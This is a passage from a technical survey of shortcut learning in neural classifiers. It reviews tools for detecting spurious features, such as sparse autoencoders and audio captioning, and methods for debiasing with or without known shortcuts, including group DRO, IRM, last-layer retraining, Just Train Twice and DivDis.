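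| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with the accompanying sound | Recall without it | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

The pipeline clearly named three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. It described the fourth, wind, only vaguely, though someone could listen to the clips to find out what the description meant. It did not report the clock, which was in the dog clips but which the classifier had not learned to use.

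The dog and clock pair is the best evidence that the pipeline avoids false alarms, but it is only one case. None of the planted sounds appeared among the concepts for classifiers trained without them, but this is weaker evidence if those explanations came from clips that did not contain the sounds. The pipeline also reported "Beep" and "Explosion" for a classifier trained on applause without laughter. Bolaños and colleagues attribute the explosion to a misidentified burst of applause and the beep to music cut off by the silencing. They see unexpected concepts as a possible way to discover unplanted shortcuts, but showing that the classifier relied on them would require a further test.

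### Sparse autoencoders

The previous tools examine inputs and outputs or trace predictions back to the input. Sparse autoencoders look for the shortcut inside the network. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as part of a bird and part of the background. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal activations as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which are active for any input. In a common version, training minimizes

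‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is its reconstruction, zⱼ is the activity of feature j, and λ sets how strongly training discourages activity.

Finding features that match a shortcut is simple when the shortcut is labeled. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) used 25 labeled images per group to rank features by how closely their activity correlated with the presence of the shortcut, then switched off the top 1%. This raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9% on photographs of skin tumors, where colored bandages were a sign of a benign tumor, and from 67.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds. The labeled images could all come from one class.

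These gains are good evidence that the features encoded the shortcut. The separation was less successful in AlexNet, an older network, whose worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 20.2% to 41.2%. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a similar test for text that removes gender-predicting features from a classifier of professional biographies. This test also requires labels for the shortcut.

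In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the labels with a language model. They selected 1,152 chest X-rays, half with both a collapsed lung and a chest drain and half with neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A sparse autoencoder produced 12,288 features, and they kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Claude Opus 5.5 described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10. In one prompt, the researchers asked whether the feature marked a tube or line. In another, they asked more generally whether it marked something that was not evidence of a collapsed lung.

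The language model gave 24 features a score of at least 8 with the first prompt and 38 with the second. Both lists included a feature for a drain crossing the lung. The second list also included electrode leads, text printed on the image and padding at its border. A standard classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced groups. When Fel and colleagues penalized reliance on the features the language model had selected, several versions of their method matched or exceeded the balanced classifier.

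The search therefore found features that mattered, but it still depended partly on drain labels. To turn the features into a penalty, the researchers used another 600 X-rays with equal numbers in all four combinations of collapsed lung and drain. A developer who did not know about the drains could not have assembled that set. The test set had only 25 images per group, so one image changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. Because the method penalized the selected features together, the improvement does not show whether the classifier had also relied on the leads, text or borders.

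Sparse autoencoders may miss rarer shortcuts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, which Fel and colleagues used, recovered 43%. All four mostly found the most common features, so a drain that appears in half the X-rays is an easy case. Korznikov and colleagues also found that autoencoders with partly random components did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests with language models. Their features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones. A feature with a plausible description is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that concept.

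The automatic descriptions of features can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a feature that identified Italian subjects almost perfectly was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". The same study used a sparse autoencoder to find a real shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation, which worked because the AI texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space. The autoencoder was convenient but not necessary, since an ordinary linear classifier led to the same discovery.

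### What each tool needs and how it fails

| Tool | What it needs | What it detects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance maps | Images that contain the shortcut, and a person to read the maps | Visible cues in a particular part of the image | Highlight cues the model ignores and miss cues such as blur |
| SpRAy | Maps for many images, and a person to interpret the clusters | Different decision strategies, including unsuspected ones | Struggles with complex features and very small minority groups |
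| TCAV | A suspected feature and example images of it | Whether predictions respond to that feature | Misses features nobody tests, and missed blur even when tested |
| Counterfactual edits | A suspected feature, or a program that searches for small changes | Whether changing a feature changes the prediction | An edit may alter other features or the correct label |
| Error clustering | Task labels and enough minority examples to cause errors | Groups on which the model fails | Flags inputs that are merely difficult, and finds nothing without exceptions |
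| Learning to Split | Task labels and some minority examples | Underrepresented groups on which a model fails | May pick out mislabeled examples, and does not name the shortcut |
| Audio captioning | Clips that contain the shortcut, and several captioning models | Recognizable sounds that affect predictions | Gives vague or mistaken descriptions |
| Sparse autoencoders | Labels for the shortcut, or a person or language model to judge the features | Internal features that match a shortcut | May miss rare features, and descriptions can be wrong |

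## Trials of debiasing when the shortcut is known

Developers who know which shortcut a classifier relies on can try to train it not to. They first have to describe the shortcut in a form the training procedure can use. Most methods use group labels for at least part of the data. Others use the source of each example, a mask over the irrelevant part of each image, or an instruction in words.

### Balancing the groups

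The simplest remedy is to remove the correlation from the training data. For the thousand bird photographs, either subsampling or reweighting stops the background from predicting the label. Subsampling keeps ten photographs from each of the four groups and discards the other 960. Reweighting keeps them all but draws from each group equally often, so each photograph of a waterbird on land is drawn 49 times as often as each photograph of a waterbird on water.

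In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared these methods with standard training. For each method, they tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. The table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments |
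|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Reweighting the classes | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting the groups | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling the groups | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% |

Standard training reaches a surprisingly high worst-group accuracy of 79.7% on CelebA, almost twice the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got with the same architecture and ordinary settings. Much of the difference probably comes from the group labels in the validation set, which let Idrissi and colleagues choose the network that did best on the worst group. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell from 73.5% to 57.9% for standard training and from 78.8% to 68.4% for subsampling. Group labels in the validation set alone therefore led to higher worst-group accuracy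 (73.5%) than group labels in the training set alone (68.4%).

Subsampling Waterbirds leaves only 224 of its 4,795 training images. The network's pretraining on ImageNet must be part of the reason so few are enough. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmarks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data make poor use of it.

Reweighting also depends more on regularization than subsampling does. With a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy on average, while subsampling lost 1.5. A possible reason is that long training brings linear classifiers close to the max-margin classifier, which depends only on the examples nearest the boundary. Reweighting does not change which examples those are, but subsampling can, because it discards some of the data. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) adds that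 groups of unequal size skew the max-margin boundary, and that equal groups restore its symmetry.

Equal groups may not be the best target, however. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025), in *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning*, propose a method called GERNE that can go further. At each step it calculates the loss on a batch with the original correlation, L_b, and on a batch with a weaker one, L_lb. It then follows the gradient of

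L_lb + β(L_lb − L_b)

With two backgrounds, this has the same average effect as changing a group's share of its class from α to α + c(β + 1)(½ − α), where c is how far the second batch has moved toward balance. In the bird photographs, 2% of waterbirds are on land. With c = 0.5, setting β to 1 gives ordinary balancing by raising that share to 50%, while setting β to 1.2 raises it to 55%, so waterbirds on land outnumber those on water.

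With group labels, GERNE reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds, 92.0% on CelebA and 74.7% on CivilComments. But most of its benefit seems to come from balancing. On colored digits and corrupted photographs, going beyond balance added only 0.1 to 0.8 points to accuracy averaged equally over the groups. In a set of faces where gender predicted age, it raised accuracy on the minority group from 69.8% to 77.1%, but that measure leaves out any loss on the majority.

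### Group DRO

Some groups are harder to learn than others, so weighting them equally does not guarantee equal accuracy. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It requires a group label for every training example and minimizes the loss of the group with the highest average loss, rather than the average loss over all examples.

Sagawa and colleagues' version gives each group g a weight q_g, and the weights add up to 1. Each update multiplies a group's weight by exp(ηℓ_g), where ℓ_g is the group's current loss and η sets how fast the weights change, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The network then takes a gradient step in which each group counts in proportion to its weight. The table shows one update for the bird photographs with η = 0.1, starting from equal weights. The last column shows the weights after ten updates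 if the losses stayed the same.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.002 | 0.219 | 0.035 |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.002 | 0.219 | 0.035 |
| Waterbirds on land | 3.0 | 0.25 | 1.350 | 0.295 | 0.680 |
| Landbirds on water | 2.0 | 0.25 | 1.221 | 0.267 | 0.250 |

After ten updates, the two minority groups together count for 93% of the loss, compared with 2% in standard training. In practice, their losses would fall as the network learned, so the weights would shift more slowly.

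Weighting the group losses stops working once the network fits every training example, because every group's loss is then close to zero, even if the network has only memorized the exceptions. The network therefore has to be kept from fitting every example. Sagawa and colleagues did this with a weight penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual size, or by stopping training after one pass through the data. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

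| | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |

With ordinary settings, group DRO made no difference on CelebA, as the argument predicts, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. Regularization without group DRO made results worse. When a network cannot fit every training example, standard training leaves most of the errors in the minority groups. With the strong penalty, standard training reached 35.7% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

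Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds network, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group, before finding the largest loss. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for one of 3,498. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

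They then tuned the regularization for all three methods, again choosing by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Average / worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Reweighting the groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

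Group DRO has its clearest advantage on MNLI. Idrissi and colleagues also found this, with group DRO reaching 78.0% and both forms of balancing staying below 70%. They suspect that balancing is too drastic for a mild shortcut. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain one of the negation words, so the shortcut is no help in classifying the rest, yet subsampling would discard about 96% of the pairs to remove it. On the other three datasets, their subsampled networks did slightly better on average than group DRO.

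Group DRO can tolerate imperfect group labels. In one CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO then had 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, against 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for standard training.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and a record of which environment each example came from, but it does not require labels for the shortcut. The link between the shortcut and the label must vary in strength between environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proposes looking for features on which the same final classifier works best in every environment.

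The practical version adds a penalty to each environment's average loss R_e:

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(∂R_e(wΦ)/∂w)²], with the derivative taken at w = 1

Here Φ is the network's score for an example, and w is a single number that multiplies every score. If rescaling the scores could lower the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty.

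In Colored MNIST, color is 80% reliable in one training environment and 90% in the other, and shape is 75% reliable in both. A classifier that predicts from color with 85% confidence is overconfident in the first environment and underconfident in the second. The derivatives of its loss are 0.087 and −0.087, so its penalty is 0.015λ. A classifier that predicts from shape with 75% confidence is calibrated in both environments and has no penalty. But its loss summed over the two environments is 0.28 higher, so its total of loss and penalty is lower only if λ is more than about 19.

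In an experiment on colored digits, standard training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments but 17.1% on the test environment, where the link between color and label was reversed. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which was not given color labels, reached 70.8% and 66.9%. A network trained on gray digits, which could not use color, reached 73.5% and 73.0%, so IRM recovered most of the test accuracy that standard training lost by relying on color.

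Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that the success of invariant risk minimization (IRM) depends on having few shortcuts. In their model, the core features have the same relationship to the label everywhere, while the shortcut features' averages for each class differ between environments. Suppose a linear classifier has two shortcut features, each with a variance of 1, whose averages for the two classes are ±(1, 0.5) in one environment and ±(0.5, 1) in the other. Each feature's reliability changes between environments, but their sum always has averages of ±1.5 and a variance of 2. The best weight for the sum, twice the average divided by the variance, is therefore 1.5 in both environments. The sum passes IRM's test, and IRM will use it because it lowers the loss. If both features' relationships to the label reverse in a new environment,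 the sum will indicate the wrong class.

A third environment with averages of ±(0.2, 0.2) would expose the sum, since its average there is only 0.4. Each environment adds one equation that a combination of shortcuts has to satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that in the linear case, under mild conditions, IRM's best solution ignores the shortcuts if and only if there are more environments than shortcut features. With fewer environments, a classifier that uses only shortcuts can sometimes pass the test with a lower error rate than the best classifier that uses only core features. Colored MNIST meets the condition, with two environments and one shortcut, although the networks trained on it are not linear. Photographs could have hundreds of shortcut features.

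The result is worse for nonlinear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only core features near the training environments and behaves like a standard classifier everywhere else. Almost all the training data lies near the training environments, so the penalty is tiny, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of shortcut features grows. In an environment different enough from the training ones, the classifier uses the shortcuts on almost every example. If the shortcuts' correlations with the label reverse strongly enough there, the classifier is wrong more than 97% of the time.

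The nonlinear proof shows that IRM's objective cannot rule out such a classifier. It doesn't show that training would find one, and the construction is contrived. But IRM has also done badly in other trials. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to another set of colored digits, divided into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than standard training with either division, though training on gray digits worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with two invariant classifiers, where an unlucky choice of training environments makes IRM select the wrong one. In the worst environment, that classifier is no better than one that always outputs zero.

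### Last-layer retraining

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, change only the network's final linear layer, whereas Group DRO and IRM change how the whole network is trained. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), starts with standard training on all the data. It then discards the final layer and uses logistic regression to fit a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. The background does not predict the label in this dataset, so features that encode it are of little use. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights helps by setting unhelpful ones to exactly zero.

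The group-balanced data for deep feature reweighting (DFR) came from the validation sets, so the method required no group labels for the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer to ten different balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

| Average / worst-group accuracy | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% / 74.9% | 94.2% / 92.9% |
| CelebA | 95.3% / 46.9% | 91.3% / 88.3% |
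| MNLI | 82.8% / 65.9% | 82.1% / 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.1% / 55.6% | 87.2% / 70.1% |

DFR loses four to five points of average accuracy on three of the datasets and less than one on MNLI. It has one setting to tune and takes minutes on one graphics processor, even with more than a million images. The balanced examples should be new to the network, since refitting the layer on training examples worked significantly less well. One likely reason is that the network has already memorized the exceptions in the training data, so their features make the task look easier than it is.

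### Is the core feature there to be reweighted?

DFR can work only if the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the premise that standard training learns features "well and independently". Independence matters because a linear layer cannot separate the bird from the background if the network's features always mix the two in the same way.

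Kirichenko and colleagues tested the premise by training a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on plain gray. A network trained on gray backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the first network could recognize birds almost as well. However, it might already have learned to do so during pretraining on ImageNet.

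They therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pairs of images similar to those Shah and colleagues had used, with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a more complex picture. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear classifier could still identify the lower picture from their features with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, the new classifier did almost as well as possible on all three kinds of picture.

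This does not contradict the results of Shah and colleagues, who measured what networks used rather than what information their features contained. Hermann and Lampinen's results fit the premise less well, since training sometimes made the weaker cue harder to recover. The shortcut also suppresses the core feature at first in the XOR model, though simulated networks learned both when given enough exceptions to the shortcut and enough training time.

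Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features toward the last layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Using earlier layers would be expected to help very little if the core feature were always available in the last one. Tsoy and Konstantinov, who tested networks layer by layer, also found that some of the damage occurs before the final layer.

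The premise is therefore most likely to hold when training includes at least a few exceptions to the shortcut and lasts long enough, or when the network had already learned the core feature in pretraining. It is least likely to hold when the shortcut has no exceptions and is far simpler than the core feature. It can also hold only in part. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on images without their original textures. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% after refitting the last layer and to 60.3% after training the whole network.

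If standard features are often good enough, methods that train the whole network should not produce much better ones. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in 2022 by applying DFR to networks trained with different methods. Kirichenko and colleagues summarize the result as showing that standard features were highly competitive with those from specialized methods such as group DRO. This suggests that much of group DRO's advantage comes from how the final layer weights the features.

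The *BiasFlow* experiment on CelebA also supports this, since retraining the final layer on biased data undid almost all of group DRO's improvement. During training, Deng and colleagues tried to make the features less biased by penalizing the distance between the average features of men and women with the same hair color. Adding this penalty to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy after the biased retraining from 40.7% to 64.1%. A separate classifier's accuracy at recovering gender from the features fell from 92.5% to 72.2%, so the penalty weakened the shortcut but did not remove it. The penalty is most useful when someone else will reuse the features, since a developer who controls the final layer can retrain it on balanced data.

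### Penalizing or removing a named feature

"Right for the Right Reasons", a method Delzer and Bender describe, identifies the shortcut more directly, using a mask that marks the irrelevant part of each image. During training, it penalizes the network when an explanation attributes much of a prediction to those pixels. For the bird photographs, someone would have to outline each bird to make the masks. A mask cannot separate a color cast from the object it tints. The penalty also depends on accurate explanations, and relevance maps can miss cues such as blur.

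Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) works on the network's internal features instead. Like TCAV, it finds a direction v that represents the shortcut. One version removes that direction from the features h of every input:

h′ = h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1

One debiasing method adds the shortcut's direction to examples so that it no longer distinguishes the classes. Another penalizes the network for being sensitive to that direction. Both require shortcut labels for at least some examples.

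The estimated background direction depends heavily on which examples are compared. Suppose someone estimates it in the bird photographs by subtracting the average features of all land images from those of all water images. Since 98% of the water images and 2% of the land images show waterbirds, the result contains the background difference plus 0.96 times the difference between the two kinds of bird. Removing this direction could therefore also remove much of the core feature. Deng and colleagues warn about this problem in their own measurements. Comparing waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land avoids it, but requires some images of waterbirds on land, which are exceptions to the correlation.

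In 2024, Marks and colleagues proposed SHIFT, which uses human judgment instead of shortcut labels. They used sparse autoencoders to find the internal features of a language model that most affected a classifier's output. A person then inspected these features and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the task. In their main test, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses after training on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. After the edit and some retraining, its accuracy on balanced data was close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT can therefore work even when the training data contain no examples that break the shortcut. It requires the autoencoder to have found the shortcut and the person to recognize it, and both can fail.

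### Asking for the shortcut during training

Inoculation prompting, which two research teams introduced in 2025, applies to language models that follow instructions. Developers add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. Wichers and colleagues tried this on restaurant reviews in which mentions of the atmosphere correlated with a particular rating. During training, they instructed the model to use that correlation. When tested without the instruction, the model relied on the correlation less than one trained on the same reviews with an ordinary prompt.

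The likely explanation resembles gradient starvation. If the instruction already makes the model use the shortcut, the model answers most training examples correctly from the start, so the loss does little to train it to use the shortcut more generally. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that instructions worked better if they produced the unwanted behavior more strongly before training.

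The method needs no group labels, masks or balanced data, only a description of the shortcut and a model that can act on it. It therefore does not work with an ordinary image classifier such as a ResNet-50. The same mechanism could also have a drawback, because examples that the shortcut already explains do little to teach the model the core feature either. A model that had not already learned the core feature would have to learn it mostly from examples where the shortcut fails.

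## Trials of debiasing when the shortcut is unknown

Group DRO and last-layer retraining work only if someone has already identified the shortcut. When no one has, developers usually use the classifier's own mistakes to find examples that contradict it. A network tends to learn the easy feature first, so the examples it gets wrong early in training are likely to be those where that feature predicts the wrong label.

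### Learning from early mistakes

Nam, Cha and colleagues (*Learning from Failure*, 2020) colored handwritten digits so that each digit had its own color in 99% of its training images. A network trained to name the digit was 50.3% accurate on test images whose colors were unrelated to the digits, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on images without that correlation. A network trained to name the color instead was 99.97% accurate. Digit and color predicted each other equally well in training, but the digit was harder to learn, so the network trained to name the color did not rely on it.

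The losses during training differed in the same way. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on images that followed the pattern quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell later. When the task was to name the color, the two losses were almost indistinguishable.

Learning from Failure uses this difference to train two networks side by side. The first is meant to be biased, and its loss is

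(1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is p^q times the gradient of cross-entropy. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual influence, while one with p = 0.01 keeps only 10%. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it already finds easy.

The second network uses cross-entropy, with each example weighted by L_B/(L_B + L_D), where L_B is the biased network's loss on that example and L_D is the second network's own loss. Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.5 on each of two photographs of waterbirds. If the biased network has a loss of 0.02 on the bird on water and 3 on the bird on land, the weights are 0.04 and 0.86.

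When 99.5% of the digits followed the color pattern, this method raised accuracy on test images with unrelated colors from 35.3% to 63.4%. On CelebA, it raised accuracy on faces that broke the usual link between hair color and gender from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% that group DRO reached with gender labels. The method works only if the first network is strongly biased. When 99% of the digits followed the color pattern and the first network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the second scored 49.9%, no better than standard training. With the special loss for the first network, the second scored 74.0%.

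### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the same idea in a simpler way, training one network after the other. With the thousand bird photographs, the method could work as follows:

1. **Train a first classifier briefly.** Suppose it relies mainly on the background and misclassifies 18 of the 20 exceptions, along with 32 of the 980 other photographs.
2. **List its mistakes.** The list has 50 photographs, and nobody needs to know which of them are exceptions.
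3. **Repeat the mistakes.** Each of the 50 photographs now appears 100 times, the number Liu and colleagues used for Waterbirds, and the other 950 appear once. This makes 5,950 photographs.
4. **Train a new classifier on the enlarged set.**

The enlarged set contains 1,802 copies of exceptions, the photographs whose background doesn't match the label. They make up 30% of the set, so the background matches the label 70% of the time, down from 98%. A classifier that identifies the bird correctly 95% of the time would have a lower average loss than one that relies on the background, unless the repeated photographs show birds that are much harder to recognize.

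The first training run has to stop at the right time, because after too short a run the network's mistakes are a poor guide to the shortcut, and after too long a run it has memorized the exceptions and the list of mistakes is empty. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first run lasted 40 to 60 passes through the data and less well outside that range.

Liu and colleagues used the group labels to check which Waterbirds images were on the list. It contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the smallest group, but these made up only 19.1% of the list. The reported rates imply that more than half of the list consisted of waterbirds on water, where the background correctly indicates the class. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so the first network probably misclassified many of them simply because the class was rare.

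These apparent false alarms helped, since removing the waterbirds on water from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Repeating only the true exceptions, identified with group labels, gave 75.9%. The method therefore works both by balancing the classes and by finding exceptions to the shortcut.

The table compares the methods, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second.

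| | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Group DRO, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 72.6% | 91.2% / 78.0% | 93.3% / 86.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 95.6% / 47.2% | 85.1% / 77.2% | 88.0% / 81.1% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MNLI | 82.4% / 67.9% | 80.8% / 70.2% | 78.6% / 72.6% | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 92.6% / 57.4% | 92.5% / 58.8% | 91.1% / 69.3% | 88.9% / 69.9% |

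On average, Just Train Twice closed three quarters of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. It lost more average accuracy than group DRO on CelebA and MNLI. Its list of mistakes was least precise on MNLI, where only 2.2% of the examples came from the worst group.

### Group labels in the validation set

Neither method uses group labels to train the networks. But Liu and colleagues chose the settings, including the length of the first run and the number of repetitions, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, most of the benefit disappeared.

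| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned by worst group | Waterbirds, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by worst group | CelebA, tuned by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Tuning by average accuracy usually led to weaker regularization and longer training, which make it easier for a network to memorize the exceptions. Avoiding this takes few labels. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% with 119 labeled validation images from Waterbirds, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But labeling even 119 images by background requires knowing about the background, so the people who tuned the method knew the shortcut, even though the training procedure did not use that knowledge.

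### When the shortcut has no exceptions

Both methods also need exceptions in the training data. If the 20 exceptions were removed from the bird photographs, a classifier that used only the background would make no mistakes, so there would be no misclassified photographs to repeat.

No method could solve this problem from the labels alone. Someone classifying habitats could use the same 980 photographs, with the labels "water" and "land" in place of "waterbird" and "landbird". A training method would receive the same images in the same two classes, so it would produce the same classifier for both tasks. Given a photograph of a waterbird on land, that classifier would be wrong for one of the two tasks.

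Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, state this limit more generally, for all classifiers whose average loss on the training distribution is below some small value. These classifiers make nearly the same predictions on that distribution, so held-out data from the same source cannot distinguish them either. Identifying the classifier people want requires other information, such as data from another source or an assumption about what shortcuts look like.

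### Training models to disagree

Lee and colleagues get the missing information from unlabeled images in which the shortcut and the core feature sometimes indicate different classes. Their method, DivDis, trains a network with two output layers, called heads. Training fits both heads to the training labels and penalizes statistical dependence between their predictions on the unlabeled images. One head might then rely on the bird and the other on the background.

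The penalty is the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. Suppose the unlabeled photographs have equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. The mutual information is then ln 2, or about 0.69, if both heads follow the background, and zero if one follows the background and the other the bird. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a head could use the same feature as the other and give the opposite answer.

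A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets more of them right. One label can be enough to choose between two heads, though most of the experiments used 16.

On a version of Waterbirds whose training data had no exceptions to the shortcut, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Choosing the better of two independently trained networks in the same way gave 36.0%, so the penalty was essential. DivDis with four labels did better than last-layer retraining with 128 labels.

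DivDis depends less on group labels for tuning, but it is not consistently better than Just Train Twice. On the original Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% when tuned by worst-group accuracy and 81.0% when tuned by average accuracy. On CelebA it was 55.0% either way, well below the 81.1% that Just Train Twice reached with group labels for tuning.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after the other. The first model, trained in the standard way, will probably learn the shortcut. The second has to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabeled images. For two classes, the penalty on each unlabeled image is −ln of the probability that the two models disagree. If both give "waterbird" a probability of 0.9, they disagree with probability 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model gives "waterbird" a probability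 of 0.1 instead, the penalty is 0.20.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case with two features, such as color and shape, that each match the label perfectly in training. If the first model uses only color and the unlabeled data contain all the combinations missing from training, the best second model uses only shape. This is because a second model that disagrees with the first where color and shape conflict must predict the label that matches the shape.

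The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of unlabeled data. Pagliardini and colleagues tested the method on images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a matching handwritten digit above each car or truck. A model trained the standard way scored 50.0% when the digits were random. The second model scored 73.3% when the unlabeled images also showed cars and trucks, but 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. If unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can disagree with the first on them without learning a new feature for the task.

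Unlabeled images from a new hospital may be easy to get. On Camelyon17, the method raised accuracy at the test hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% with unlabeled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% with images from a different one.

### Inferring the shortcut from a network's features

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) assumes that a shortcut is something shared by examples of different classes that a classifier gives the same label. For example, if a classifier labels both waterbirds on water and landbirds on water as "waterbird", the shortcut could be the water.

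The method keeps the network's features fixed and searches for a small set of directions in them. The part of each example's features that lies along these directions should be enough to reproduce the classifier's prediction, whether it was right or wrong. The method then refits the final layer to minimize

λ · L_ori / L_spu

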